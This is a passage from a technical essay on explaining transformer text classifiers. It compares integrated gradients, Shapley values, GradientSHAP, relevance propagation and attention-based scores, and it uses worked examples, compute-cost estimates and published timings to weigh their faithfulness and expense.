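The baseline matters as much for integrated gradients as the mask token does for SHAP. Sarpong and Commey show this with a model that multiplies two features, evaluated at the input (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives each feature 0.5. With a baseline of (1, 0), it gives the first feature 0 and the second 1, because only the second feature changes. Likewise, a text baseline that already contained "not" would give "not" a score of zero.

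For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an all-zero embedding as the baseline. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a vector of length zero is a natural way to represent no importance. They tested this baseline on a network that sorts questions by the type of answer they need. The scores highlighted sensible phrases, such as "how many" for numerical questions, but also showed that the network treated the name "charles" as evidence for a yes/no question.

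However, the zero vector is not the embedding of any token, and Hase and colleagues found that replacing words with zeros hurt BERT's accuracy on film reviews much more than replacing them with mask tokens did. For BERT-type classifiers, a row of mask-token embeddings seems a better baseline. It also makes F(x′) equal to SHAP's base value, so both methods divide the same total. If an analyst runs SHAP with mask tokens but integrated gradients from zeros, the different baselines will cause some of the disagreement between the two sets of scores.

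Choosing a baseline also means deciding how to treat the start and end markers. In the translation example, Sundararajan and colleagues left them unchanged. A marker that is the same in the input and the baseline gets no credit, so the total is divided among the words alone.

Arras and colleagues left integrated gradients out of their comparison partly because of these choices. In ordinary use nobody knows the correct attribution, so we can't use it to tune the baseline. This objection is fair, but it also applies to SHAP.

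### The exact link to Shapley values

Integrated gradients and Shapley values both start from a fully masked text and end at the full text. The two calculations give identical results if we interpolate between the scores of masked texts using the method in *Multilinear Extensions of Games* (Owen, 1972).

Instead of being either visible or hidden, let each token be visible with some probability, independently of the others. Owen's extension f is the expected output:

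f(p) = Σ over all S of [product of p(j) for j in S] × [product of (1 − p(j)) for j not in S] × v(S)

When every token's probability of being visible is 0 or 1, f equals v for the corresponding masked text. Between those values, f changes smoothly, so it has gradients. Its gradient for token i is the expected output with i visible minus the expected output with i hidden. This difference is i's average marginal contribution when the other tokens are visible at random.

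Now raise all the probabilities together from 0 to 1, so that they always share one value t. This path is the diagonal of the cube of possible probabilities. For "not", three kinds of situation matter:

- "Bad" and "film" are both hidden, with probability (1 − t)², and "not" adds −1.
- One of them is visible. Each of the two cases has probability t(1 − t). "Not" adds 5 if the visible word is "bad" and 0 if it is "film".
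- Both are visible, with probability t², and "not" adds 7.

The gradient for "not" is therefore

−(1 − t)² + 5t(1 − t) + 7t² = −1 + 7t + t²

and its integral from 0 to 1 is −1 + 3.5 + 0.33 = 2.83, the Shapley value. In the same way, the gradient for "bad" is −3 + 5t + t², which integrates to −0.17, and the gradient for "film" is t², which integrates to 0.33.

| Probability of being visible, t | not | bad | film |
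|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −3 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.81 | −1.69 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 2.75 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 4.81 | 1.31 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| **Average over the whole path** | **2.83** | **−0.17** | **0.33** |

The row at t = 0 gives the scores from showing each token alone, and the row at t = 1 gives the scores from hiding one token at a time. At t = 0.5 every subset is equally likely, which gives the Banzhaf values. The Shapley value is the average over the whole range of t. The score of "bad" is near zero because its gradient is negative while the text is mostly hidden and turns positive just after the halfway point, so the two parts nearly cancel.

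To see why the method works for any text, give every token a random arrival time between 0 and 1. The arrival times put the tokens in a random order, with every order equally likely. If token i arrives at time t, each of the others has already arrived with probability t. So averaging over t is the same as averaging over orderings. The general formula, as *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets it out, is

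φ(i) = ∫ from t = 0 to 1 of Σ over all S without i of t^|S| × (1 − t)^(M − 1 − |S|) × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] dt

The integral of t^|S| × (1 − t)^(M − 1 − |S|) over t from 0 to 1 is |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!, which is the weight w(S) in the subset form of the Shapley value.

Shapley values still take a lot of computation despite this result. One point on the diagonal already involves every masked version of the text, and a backward pass through the classifier doesn't give the gradient of f, so we can only estimate that gradient by sampling. *A Multilinear Sampling Algorithm to Estimate Shapley Values* (2020) does this by stepping through values of t, drawing random masks at each one and measuring what each token adds. This requires only model calls, so it works on a black box. It is a third way of sampling Shapley values, besides random orderings and regression. *DU-Shapley* (2023), a paper on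 valuing datasets, uses a version of it for comparison.

The curve for "not" also shows how the placement of steps affects accuracy. Fifty equal steps, each measured at its far end as in Sundararajan and colleagues' formula, give 2.91. Captum's path methods default to Gauss–Legendre quadrature, which spaces and weights the points so that a few of them integrate smooth curves very accurately. On this curve, two such points (t = 0.21 and t = 0.79) give the exact answer. Captum still defaults to 50 points because a transformer's output along a path is far less regular than a quadratic.

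### Why integrated gradients gives a different answer

Owen's extension averages the outputs for real masked texts. Integrated gradients also follows a diagonal, but it passes partly blended embeddings through the network and uses the resulting gradients. Even with a baseline of mask tokens, only the two ends of its path are real masked texts.

Suppose the formula for f used the square of the strength of "not", so that "not" at half strength had only a quarter of its effect. The network would still give the same eight outputs for the masked versions of "not bad film", and the Shapley values would stay the same because they depend only on those outputs. Integrated gradients would now give 4.17 to "not", −1.25 to "bad" and 0.08 to "film", which also sum to 3. The score for "not" rises because most of its effect comes late in the path, when "bad" is nearly at full strength and there is more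 to reverse. "Bad" scores lower because the effect of "not" is weak for more of the path.

Sundararajan and colleagues give a simpler example, the function min(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Along the straight line between those points, x₁ is always smaller, so integrated gradients gives it all the credit. The Shapley values are 0.5 each, because raising either feature alone leaves the output at zero. Sundararajan and colleagues consider it somewhat subjective which answer is preferable.

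A theoretical argument supports the straight line that integrated gradients uses. Every path from the baseline to the input gives scores that satisfy completeness, linearity and the dummy property, but among methods that use a single path, only the straight line always treats interchangeable features equally. The axioms still don't determine which method to use, because Shapley values also satisfy them by averaging over many paths, each of which switches on one feature at a time.

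Sundararajan and colleagues also raise the out-of-distribution objection against Shapley values. For text, it arguably applies more to their own method, integrated gradients, because BERT's training included sentences with mask tokens but no vectors that are 40% "bad" and 60% mask token.

### GradientSHAP

GradientSHAP replaces the single baseline with a collection of baselines. For each sample, it picks a random baseline and a random point on the line between that baseline and the input, then multiplies the gradient at that point by the difference between the input and the baseline. It can also add a little noise to the input. The final scores are averages over the samples, and Captum uses five samples by default.

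Despite its name, the method doesn't generally estimate the Shapley values of a masked-text game. With one baseline and no added noise, it is a random estimate of integrated gradients. In the second network above, it would converge on 4.17 for "not", while the Shapley value is 2.83. According to Captum's documentation, the scores approximate SHAP values when the features are independent and the model is linear between the baselines and the input. A classifier that handles "not bad" correctly breaks the second condition. Five samples also leave a good deal of random variation, and the scores add up to the right total only on average.

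### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also works backwards through the network, but it passes down shares of the output instead of gradients. It starts with the class's logit and divides it among the neurons that produced it, in proportion to their contributions. It then divides each neuron's share among the neurons below in the same way, down to the embeddings. If a neuron's value of 4 came from contributions of 6 and −2, and its share of the logit is 8, the two inputs get 12 and −4. When contributions nearly cancel, this division would produce very large numbers, so the usual rule adds a small constant to the denominator.

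Sarpong and Commey note that in a network of simple ReLU neurons without constant terms, this rule gives the same scores as gradient × input. In a transformer, the method differs mostly in how it treats the other components. Attention is the difficult one, because it multiplies two things that depend on the text: a weight, which controls how much one token draws on another, and a value vector, which carries the information. Earlier versions of LRP treated the weight as a constant and passed all the credit to the value vector. As a result, a word that matters mainly because it redirects attention gets no credit for that effect.

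AttnLRP gives half of the share to the attention weight and half to the value vector, then traces the weight's half back to the tokens that determined the weight. Arras and colleagues, who explain and test the method, showed that it needs no special backward pass. They rewrote a few layers to change their gradients but not their outputs, then ran ordinary gradient × input.

The rewriting makes a large difference. In one test, the model chose between the singular and plural form of a verb, and a good explanation should point to the verb's subject. With BERT, AttnLRP placed the subject among its top two tokens in 78% of sentences, compared with 29% for plain gradient × input.

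The scores divide up the whole logit, with no baseline subtracted, so they are not directly comparable with SHAP's. They also add up to the logit only approximately, because the network's constant terms absorb some of the credit and AttnLRP's rule for softmax doesn't preserve it exactly. Sundararajan and colleagues raise a more basic objection, showing with a small example that LRP can give different scores for two networks that compute the same function. Gradients don't have this problem, and neither do black-box methods, which use only the network's outputs.

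### Attention weights and rollout

Transformers calculate attention weights for every text anyway, so using them as an explanation costs almost nothing. In each layer, the network turns every token's vector into a query, a key and a value. The weights are

A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)

where Q and K hold the queries and keys and d is their length. Row i of A contains positive numbers that sum to one, and they determine how much of each token's value vector goes into the new vector for token i. BERT's standard version has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, so one text produces 144 of these tables.

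BERT-type classifiers base their decision on the vector of the start marker, also called the classification token. The simplest attention explanation therefore takes that token's row of attention weights, often from the last layer, and averages it over the heads. The resulting scores are never negative, and they are the same for every class, so they can't distinguish evidence for "positive" from evidence for "negative". They also ignore the value vectors, so a token can score high even when its value vector has no effect on the classifier's output.

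By the last layer, moreover, the vector at the position of "bad" is no longer about "bad" alone, because it has absorbed information from its neighbours. Attention rollout tries to account for this mixing. As Sarpong and Commey give it, the method averages each layer's weights with the identity matrix, to represent the part of each vector that skips the attention step, and multiplies the results across layers:

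rollout = [(A(L) + I)/2] × … × [(A(2) + I)/2] × [(A(1) + I)/2]

Suppose that in the first of two layers "bad" puts a weight of 0.6 on "not", and in the second the classification token puts 0.8 on "bad" and nothing on "not". The last layer's weights alone give "not" a score of zero. Rollout includes the route through "bad" by multiplying half of each weight, which gives 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. But rollout scores still have no sign, aren't specific to a class, and ignore the value vectors.

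Special tokens cause trouble for all these methods, because the attention that goes to the start and end markers leaves less for the words. Dropping the markers and rescaling the remaining scores makes them look tidier but hides how little of the attention went to words. More elaborate methods can have the same problem. In Arras and colleagues' Llama examples, ALTI-Logit, which traces contributions to the logit through the attention layers, gave high importance to the start marker as well as the correct word.

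### Weighting attention by its gradient

A backward pass can measure how much each attention weight affects the class score. Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, build on a method of this kind, Grad-SAM. It multiplies each weight by its gradient, sets negative gradients to zero, and averages over the L layers and H heads:

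M = (1/LH) × Σ over layers and heads of A × max(0, G)

Here G holds the gradients of the class's logit with respect to the weights in A, and the multiplication is entry by entry. The scores now depend on the class, and a large weight that makes no difference to the output gets a score near zero. Dropping the negative gradients removes evidence against the class.

Eggen and colleagues then use M to define cooperative games and calculate their Shapley values. In the version that performed best, the value of a set of tokens is the sum of the classification token's entries in M for those tokens. Each token adds its own entry to any set it joins, so that entry is its Shapley value, as they point out. The scores satisfy Shapley's axioms, but for a game about attention. They aren't guaranteed to sum to the change in the classifier's output or to reflect what happens when a token is removed.

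### What each method requires

| Method | Access | What the scores add up to | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | Backward pass | Nothing in particular | Saturation, noise, no sign |
| Gradient × input | Backward pass | The output, if the model is linear | Saturation, noise |
| Integrated gradients | Backward passes on blended embeddings | Output minus baseline output | Poor baseline, too few steps |
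| GradientSHAP | The same, with several baselines | The same, on average | Few samples, unsuitable baselines |
| AttnLRP | Backward pass through modified layers | Roughly the logit | Scores depend on how the network is built |
| Raw attention, rollout | Attention weights | 1 | Special tokens, no class, no sign |
| Gradient-weighted attention | Attention weights and backward pass | Nothing in particular | Ignores evidence against the class |

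None of these methods work with a service that only accepts strings and returns scores. Even with a local copy of the model, the deployment format may support only forward passes, and many fast attention implementations never store the full tables of weights, so the user has to switch to slower code to see them. AttnLRP needs the most work because someone has to write the modified layers for each architecture.

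### Is attention an explanation?

Many papers once presented attention weights as an explanation because the weights look so much like one. Jain and Wallace (2019) challenged this practice in *Attention is not Explanation*. They mainly studied recurrent networks, which process a text one token at a time, with a single attention layer on top. Their tasks included sentiment, news topics, medical records and question answering.

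"Attention is not Explanation" (Jain and Wallace, 2019) compared each token's attention weight with its gradient and with the effect of leaving the token out. The rankings often agreed only weakly. Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights while keeping the rest of the trained network fixed. Shuffling the weights often had little effect on the output, and for many texts they could construct very different weights that left the prediction almost unchanged. They argued that we can't present the words a network attended to as the reason for its prediction if it would have made the same prediction while attending to quite different words.

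Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected in *Attention is not not Explanation* that a network learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, so overwriting the weights for one text at a time produces something no training run would have produced. They also thought Jain and Wallace were asking too much, since a prediction can have more than one valid explanation.

They replaced the learned attention with equal weights for all tokens. On some datasets accuracy barely fell, so those datasets can't show whether attention explains the model's predictions. They retrained the network with different random seeds to see how much the attention weights vary from the seed alone. They also trained complete models to copy the original's predictions while attending to different words, which is a stricter test than searching for new weights for each text separately.

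Finally, they gave the attention weights from a trained network to a much simpler model that processes each word without its context. The simple model did better with these weights than with equal ones, and the weights from the deliberately different models helped it less. So the original weights contained information about which words matter for the task.

The two papers are more compatible than their titles suggest. Jain and Wallace showed that attention weights are not the only possible account of a prediction, and Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that they are not arbitrary either. The first finding matters more to someone who needs to know which words influenced a particular output. Sundararajan and colleagues had already given a simple reason for caution in 2017. In a recurrent network with attention, a word can also influence the output through the network's memory, and the attention weights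 don't show that influence. Transformers have no recurrent memory, but information can bypass attention there too, and there are 144 tables of weights to interpret instead of one.

Later results on transformers mostly favour combining attention with gradients. Eggen and colleagues took existing BERT classifiers, masked the tokens that each method ranked highest, and measured how far the predicted class's probability fell. On film-review sentences, the average fall was 0.13 for the classification token's raw attention, 0.23 for the gradient-weighted version and 0.22 for SHAP, against 0.07 for random scores. Raw attention did clearly better than chance, as Wiegreffe and Pinter would expect, but much worse than the other two methods.

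In a preliminary check on a few sentences, Eggen and colleagues also compared attention between pairs of words with the pairs' Shapley interaction values. The raw attention weights correlated weakly and inconsistently with these values, while the gradients with respect to the weights correlated more strongly. A high attention weight between "not" and "bad" is therefore poor evidence that the classifier's output reflects the negation.

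## Why SHAP is slower, in model passes and measured seconds

With its default settings for text, the SHAP library runs the classifier up to 500 times to explain one prediction. Gradient × input needs one forward pass and one backward pass, so SHAP can take roughly 170 to 250 times as much computation. Integrated gradients repeats the gradient calculation, usually 50 times, which reduces the ratio to about 3 to 5. The difference in seconds also depends on the hardware, the length of the text and how many masked texts the software can process at once.

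### Passes per explanation

Captum's *Algorithm Comparison Matrix* lists how many inputs each method puts through the model and whether it needs backward passes. The last column below converts these into forward passes, assuming that a forward and a backward pass together take as much compute as two to three forward passes.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Cost in forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
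| Attention weights | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Gradient × input, saliency | 1 | 1 | 2–3 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 1 | 1 | 2–3 |
| GradientSHAP, 5 samples | 5 | 5 | 10–15 |
| Integrated gradients, 50 steps | 50 | 50 | 100–150 |
| PartitionExplainer, default budget | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 masks | about 2,000 | 0 | about 2,000 |
| 25 orderings of M tokens | 25(M − 1) + 2 | 0 | 2,477 for 100 tokens |

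KernelSHAP with 2,000 masks therefore takes 13 to 20 times as much computation as integrated gradients, and 670 to 1,000 times as much as gradient × input. Sarpong and Commey give the amount of computation for KernelSHAP as the number of masks times the number of features. Each mask takes one forward pass however many features the text has, but longer texts need more masks for the same accuracy.

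Most of these numbers are settings the user can change. PartitionExplainer also stops early when it has nothing left to split. A 16-token text with a balanced tree takes 172 calls, which is 57 to 86 times the compute of gradient × input and at most 1.7 times that of integrated gradients. For a short sentence, choosing integrated gradients over SHAP therefore saves very little compute.

The evaluation budget can also understate the number of model calls. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) used SHAP with random orderings to explain language models that classified rows of financial tables. The budget of 200 evaluations was enough for four orderings of the 21 features. Each evaluation took five model calls because it filled in the hidden features from five background rows. The paper puts the total at about 440 calls per row, which corresponds to 22 evaluations per ordering. But it also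 says that SHAP makes about 42 evaluations per ordering (it goes through each one in both directions), which would mean 840 calls. With an ordinary text classifier, each evaluation takes only one call, because SHAP's text masker produces one string per mask.

### What a backward pass costs

Most of a transformer's computation is multiplying vectors by weight matrices. Multiplying one token's vector of 768 numbers by a 768 × 768 matrix takes 589,824 multiplications. In the backward pass, the software multiplies a vector of gradients by the transpose of the same matrix, which takes another 589,824. Training also needs a gradient for every weight, which adds the same number again. An explanation doesn't use the weight gradients, so a forward and backward pass together should take about as much computation as two forward passes, or about three if the software computes those gradients anyway.

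Attention adds a little to this. Queries and keys both depend on the text, so for each multiplication that compares them in the forward pass, the backward pass needs two.

Measured times fit the estimate. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) reports times for several methods on film reviews that two language models classified as positive or negative. With Llama-3.1-8B, extracting the attention weights took 0.31 seconds and gradient × input took 0.63, a ratio of 2.0. With Mistral-7B, the times were 0.32 and 0.80 seconds, a ratio of 2.5. Extracting attention takes one forward pass plus some extra processing, so the ratio of gradient × input to a forward pass alone may be slightly higher. The times cover only two models on one graphics processor, and I expect some variation elsewhere, but the order of magnitude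 follows from the arithmetic.

A backward pass takes less time if it stops before it reaches the embeddings. Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, combines attention with gradients taken at the attention layers. It took 0.32 seconds on Llama, hardly more than attention alone.

### When integrated gradients costs as much as SHAP

Captum defaults to 50 steps, but some users choose many more. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) used 300 steps to explain a text classifier. At two to three forward passes per step, that is equivalent to 600 to 900 forward passes, more than PartitionExplainer's entire budget. The same paper tried a sequential variant that follows a separate path for each token, so the computation also grows with the number of tokens. For a 100-token text, 50 steps per token would mean 5,000 gradient calculations, equivalent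 to 10,000 to 15,000 forward passes. To reduce the computation, the paper cut the variant from 300 steps to 50 on all but its shortest texts.

The difference in model passes also depends on how many classes are explained. One forward pass returns the scores of every class, so SHAP can explain all of them with the same model calls. A backward pass starts from one output, so a gradient method needs another backward pass for each additional class.

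Explaining all six classes of an emotion classifier with gradient × input takes one forward pass and six backward passes, which together use as much compute as 7 to 13 forward passes. Integrated gradients repeats this at each of its 50 steps, for a total equivalent to 350 to 650 forward passes. Default SHAP needs 500 regardless of the number of classes, so with 20 classes, integrated gradients would take two to four times as much compute. SHAP loses this advantage if the user only wants to explain the predicted class, which is more common, or if there are only two classes, because a single explanation of the log-odds covers both.

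### Batching, memory and text length

A graphics processor can run many texts through a classifier at once, and one short text leaves much of it idle. SHAP's masked texts are separate inputs, so they can be processed in batches. If a batch of 32 takes only twice as long as one text, then 500 masked texts take about as long as 31 single predictions. Gradient × input processes only one text per explanation, so it gains from batching only when the user is explaining many texts. For one explanation on a fast processor, SHAP's disadvantage in seconds can therefore be smaller than the pass count suggests. For thousands of explanations, both methods can use the processor fully, and SHAP should again take roughly 170 to 250 times as long.

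*PLEX* (Rahulamathavan, Farooq and De Silva, 2025) reports a method that predicts word scores without masked texts. Compared with SHAP and LIME, it reduced explanation time by two orders of magnitude and computation by four orders. Parallel processing is a likely reason the time saving was so much smaller.

Some estimators are easier to batch than others. KernelSHAP draws its masks before running the classifier, so it can send them in batches of any size. PartitionExplainer has to send its 500 texts in stages because the next group of tokens to split depends on earlier outputs. Yang and colleagues describe ordering-based sampling as slow because it reveals tokens one after another. That slowness seems to come from the software, since the orderings are random and the masked texts don't depend on the classifier's outputs, so a program could prepare them all in advance.

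Integrated gradients can also process its steps in batches, but memory limits the batch size sooner than it does for SHAP. In a forward pass, the software can discard each layer's intermediate results once the next layer has used them. A backward pass needs those results again, so the software must keep them for every layer. For a 512-token text, the 144 attention tables in BERT's standard version contain about 38 million numbers, which take up 151 megabytes at four bytes each. Processing 50 steps in one batch would take 7.5 gigabytes for the attention tables alone. A forward pass that discards each layer's tables needs about 13 megabytes for them per text at a time.

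Smaller batches save memory but take longer. Huang and Chan ran integrated gradients with only 16 steps, in batches of eight, as a compromise between stable scores and memory use. This took 6.45 seconds on Llama, or 0.40 per step, compared with 0.63 for a single gradient calculation, so batching saved about a third of the time. The saving would probably be larger for BERT, because Llama, with eight billion weights, keeps the processor fairly busy even with one review.

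Longer texts make every method slower because each pass has more tokens to process. Doubling the length doubles most of the work in a pass and quadruples the size of the attention tables. Gradient methods still need the same number of passes, but ordering-based sampling needs about twice as many, so its total computation rises at least fourfold. For 400 tokens, 25 orderings take 9,977 calls. With KernelSHAP, the user chooses the number of masks, but using the same number for a longer text gives noisier scores. PartitionExplainer stays at 500 calls but leaves longer phrases unsplit.

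### How many calls a stable ranking needs

Using fewer model passes saves time only if the resulting scores are usable. Yang and colleagues tested this by running SHAP estimators repeatedly on the same texts, changing only the random seed. They used BERT classifiers fine-tuned on two datasets. Yelp-Polarity contains restaurant reviews to classify as positive or negative, and MNLI contains pairs of sentences, where the model judges whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They took 500 texts from each dataset, used five seeds, and ran Captum's implementations on one Nvidia A100. They replaced hidden tokens with padding tokens.

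They measured agreement between two runs with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when both runs rank the tokens in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. They also counted how many of the top five tokens the two runs shared.

| Estimator | Yelp: seconds per text | Yelp: rank correlation | Yelp: shared top 5 | MNLI: seconds per text | MNLI: rank correlation | MNLI: shared top 5 |
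|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 25 masks | 1.92 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.97 |
| KernelSHAP, 200 masks | 3.47 | 0.16 | 1.09 | 2.04 | 0.24 | 1.79 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 masks | 33.40 | 0.37 | 2.45 | 20.39 | 0.52 | 3.19 |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 masks | 123.29 | 0.63 | 3.73 | 89.48 | 0.76 | 4.08 |
| 25 orderings | 183.72 | 0.84 | 3.41 | 128.07 | 0.75 | 3.54 |

With 200 masks, two runs on the same restaurant review agreed on about one of the five most important tokens. I think this is the most useful number in the table, because people often read only the top few words of an explanation. A user who ran KernelSHAP once couldn't tell that another seed would highlight about four different words.

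Yang and colleagues treat a correlation above 0.40 as acceptable and conclude that reaching it usually takes thousands of model calls. On Yelp, 2,000 masks fell slightly short. The correlation covers all tokens, including many with scores near zero whose order hardly matters, so it probably makes the rankings look somewhat worse than they are. The top-five counts don't have this problem, but with 2,000 masks the Yelp runs still shared only about half of their top five tokens.

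In the table, 25 means 25 masked texts for KernelSHAP but 25 complete orderings for the other method, and each ordering reveals every token in turn. That is why 25 orderings took almost a hundred times as long as 25 masks on Yelp. The paper's introduction gives about 183 seconds as KernelSHAP's time, but the results table lists that time for the 25 orderings.

The 128 seconds measured for orderings on MNLI looks too long. KernelSHAP took about 0.01 seconds per masked text there, so 128 seconds would be enough for about 12,500 texts. 25 orderings of 500 tokens would need that many, but most MNLI pairs have only a few dozen tokens. The program may have also revealed the padding that fills a short text up to BERT's limit of 512 tokens. Whatever the reason, a more careful implementation should take much less time on short texts.

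A low average error does not mean the ranking is stable. With 25 masks on Yelp, the mean squared difference between two runs rounded to 0.00, but their rankings were nearly unrelated. Most token scores are small, so the scores can differ very little between runs and still rank the tokens completely differently.

On both datasets, agreement between seeds had already fallen noticeably at 20 tokens and kept falling for longer texts. A budget that works for single sentences can therefore be far too small for reviews.

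Yang and colleagues also compared faster estimates with the scores from 25 orderings, their stand-in for the exact Shapley values. On Yelp, the correlation with these scores was 0.52 for two orderings and 0.51 for KernelSHAP with 2,000 masks. If time is proportional to the number of orderings, two orderings would take about 15 seconds, less than half as long as KernelSHAP with 2,000 masks. Five orderings would take about 37 seconds and had a correlation of 0.69, close to the 0.70 that KernelSHAP reached with 8,000 masks in 123 seconds. On MNLI, however, KernelSHAP with 2,000 masks had a higher correlation than five orderings (0.60 against 0.55) and took slightly less time.

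The comparison probably favours orderings, because the reference also comes from orderings, but it still gives reason to doubt that regression is always more efficient for long texts. On 14-token reviews, Fumagalli and colleagues found regression much more accurate for the same number of calls. The KernelSHAP version Yang and colleagues describe draws each mask independently, rather than in the complementary pairs that Covert and Lee found very helpful on tabular data. A paired version might well need fewer masks for the same stability.

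Gradient × input and integrated gradients don't use random masks, so two runs give the same scores apart from rounding, and neither method needs extra passes to settle the ranking. GradientSHAP does, because it samples random points. Yang and colleagues didn't time gradient methods, but their figures allow a rough estimate. KernelSHAP with 200 masks took more than 150 times as long as one ordinary prediction, so a prediction took at most 0.023 seconds. Gradient × input should then take no more than about 0.07 seconds, and integrated gradients with 50 steps no more than about 3.5 seconds. By comparison, KernelSHAP took 123 seconds to reach a correlation of 0.63 on Yelp.

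The same figures suggest that batching saved little time in these runs. Processing 200 masked texts took at least three quarters as long as 200 separate predictions would have. Better batching could probably reduce all the KernelSHAP times considerably on a processor as powerful as an A100.

Yang and colleagues didn't test PartitionExplainer, whose scores hardly vary between runs, and a stable ranking from any method can still be wrong.

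### Timings on larger language models

Huang and Chan's timings show how much longer explanations take when the classifier is a language model. They ran the tests on IMDb film reviews with a single 48-gigabyte graphics processor.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B (seconds) | Mistral-7B (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Gradient × input | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Saliency | 0.63 | 0.81 |
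| DeepLIFT | 0.95 | 1.35 |
| Integrated gradients, 16 steps | 6.45 | 9.05 |
| ReAGent | 17.50 | 18.70 |
| Value Zeroing | 45.20 | 47.80 |

At the same speed per step, integrated gradients with the usual 50 steps would take about 20 seconds on Llama and 28 on Mistral. ReAGent and Value Zeroing are slow because they rerun the model on many altered versions of the text. ReAGent replaces words with suggestions from a second language model, and it would have taken longer if Huang and Chan hadn't limited the number of replacements. Value Zeroing removes the information that a token passes to the others and measures the effect. It took about as long as 150 forward passes on both models.

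They didn't time SHAP, but we can estimate how long it would take from the 0.31 seconds a forward pass took on Llama. The default 500 calls would take about 155 seconds if the program ran them one at a time, and perhaps 100 if batching helped as much as it did for integrated gradients. That is 160 to 250 times as long as gradient × input and five to eight times as long as 50-step integrated gradients. KernelSHAP would take up to ten minutes per review with 2,000 masks and up to 41 minutes with 8,000.

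### Default SHAP on two laptops

SHAP's sentiment notebook explains 20 film reviews, each cut to 500 characters, with DistilBERT on an Apple laptop's graphics processor. The run took 2 minutes and 32 seconds, and the progress bar showed 8.02 seconds per review. With a limit of 500 calls per review, that is about 0.016 seconds per masked text. A gradient × input explanation on the same machine should take well under a tenth of a second.

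Single timings like these are imprecise. The notebook runs SHAP three times on its first two reviews, using the log-odds scale and equivalent settings each time. The scores were identical, but the progress bar showed 17.6, 13.8 and 18.8 seconds per item.

Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026) measured a much longer time in *Rule of Thumb*. They ran several explanation methods on the same classifier, a fine-tuned RoBERTa that predicted the outcomes of appeals in Indian courts. They explained 101 cases on a MacBook with an M4 Pro chip, without using its graphics processor, to imitate ordinary consumer hardware. PartitionExplainer with its default 500 samples averaged 1,320 seconds (22 minutes) per case. At that rate, all 101 cases would take about 37 hours.

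Integrated gradients was quicker, as expected from its number of passes. At 2.6 seconds per model call, 50 steps should take around four to seven minutes per case, and gradient × input should take five to eight seconds. Rawal and colleagues were promoting a faster method of their own, and turning off the graphics processor made SHAP look especially slow. But many people run classifiers on ordinary processors, where SHAP could realistically take 22 minutes on a long document.

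The court study took about 165 times as long as the notebook, though both used the same algorithm with the same default budget. RoBERTa is larger than DistilBERT, the court cases were much longer than 500 characters, and the court study had no graphics processor. Times also varied a lot within the court study. Rawal and colleagues' method took about 1,160 seconds for all 101 cases, roughly as long as SHAP took for its seven fastest explanations. Those seven averaged under three minutes each, compared with 22 minutes across all the cases, probably because some judgments were much shorter than others.

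*Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) gives a more typical time for a machine with an older graphics processor, an Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti. The ferret library's six default methods, which include SHAP, together took 7 to 9 seconds per text with BERT on one dataset, and 16 to 18 seconds with ModernBERT, a newer model with about a third more weights. Fine-tuning BERT on that dataset took six minutes, as long as explaining about 45 texts.

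### When each call costs money

A user who runs the classifier through a paid service can't use gradients, so SHAP's cost should be compared with that of having no explanation. By default, explaining a prediction with SHAP costs about 500 times as much as making the prediction alone. Explaining one prediction in 500 therefore doubles the total bill, and explaining one in 100 makes it six times as large.

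Rawal and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano to classify 1,600 film reviews. Explaining every review would have taken 800,000 further calls with SHAP's defaults and eight million with LIME's default of 5,000 samples. They judged both methods infeasible even at that modest scale. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* used fewer calls per explanation, 440, but still needed 110,000 to explain the 250 rows sampled from a dataset.

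Masking doesn't make calls cheaper if the masker replaces each hidden token with one mask token, because the text stays the same length and a service that charges by the token still charges the full price. Deleting the hidden tokens instead shortens the text, by about half on average with random masks. Each call to a language model must also repeat the instructions, which may cost more than the review itself if the review is short.

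If a service takes half a second to answer, 500 calls in a row take more than four minutes. Sending 20 at a time would reduce that to about 13 seconds for the same bill, provided that the service allows that many simultaneous requests and the estimator has 20 masked texts ready to send.

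## Whether the slower explanations are more faithful

SHAP's extra model calls are justified only if they produce more faithful scores than a gradient method does. Faithfulness is hard to measure because nobody knows the correct attribution for a fine-tuned transformer. Researchers use indirect tests instead, and the method that scores best varies from test to test.

### Removing or keeping the top tokens

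The most common test, comprehensiveness, masks the highest-scoring tokens and measures how far the classifier's output falls. A large fall suggests that the output depended on those tokens. The reverse test, sufficiency, keeps those tokens and masks everything else, so a small fall is better.

The two tests can disagree even about exact scores. For the full text "not bad film", which has log-odds of 3, the Shapley values rank "not" first and "film" second, while hiding one word at a time ranks "not" first and "bad" second.

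| Top two words | Log-odds after removing them | Log-odds after keeping only them |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values: not, film | −3 | 0 |
| One word hidden at a time: not, bad | 0 | 2 |

The Shapley values do better on the removal test, where a larger fall in the output is better, with a fall of 6 against 3 for hiding one word at a time. Hiding one word at a time does better on the keeping test, where a smaller fall is better, with a fall of 1 against 3. Both rankings come from the same eight outputs, so estimation error doesn't affect them. They differ because an explanation does better on the removal test if it leaves "bad" on its own, where the word lowers the output most, and better on the keeping test if it leaves "not bad" together.

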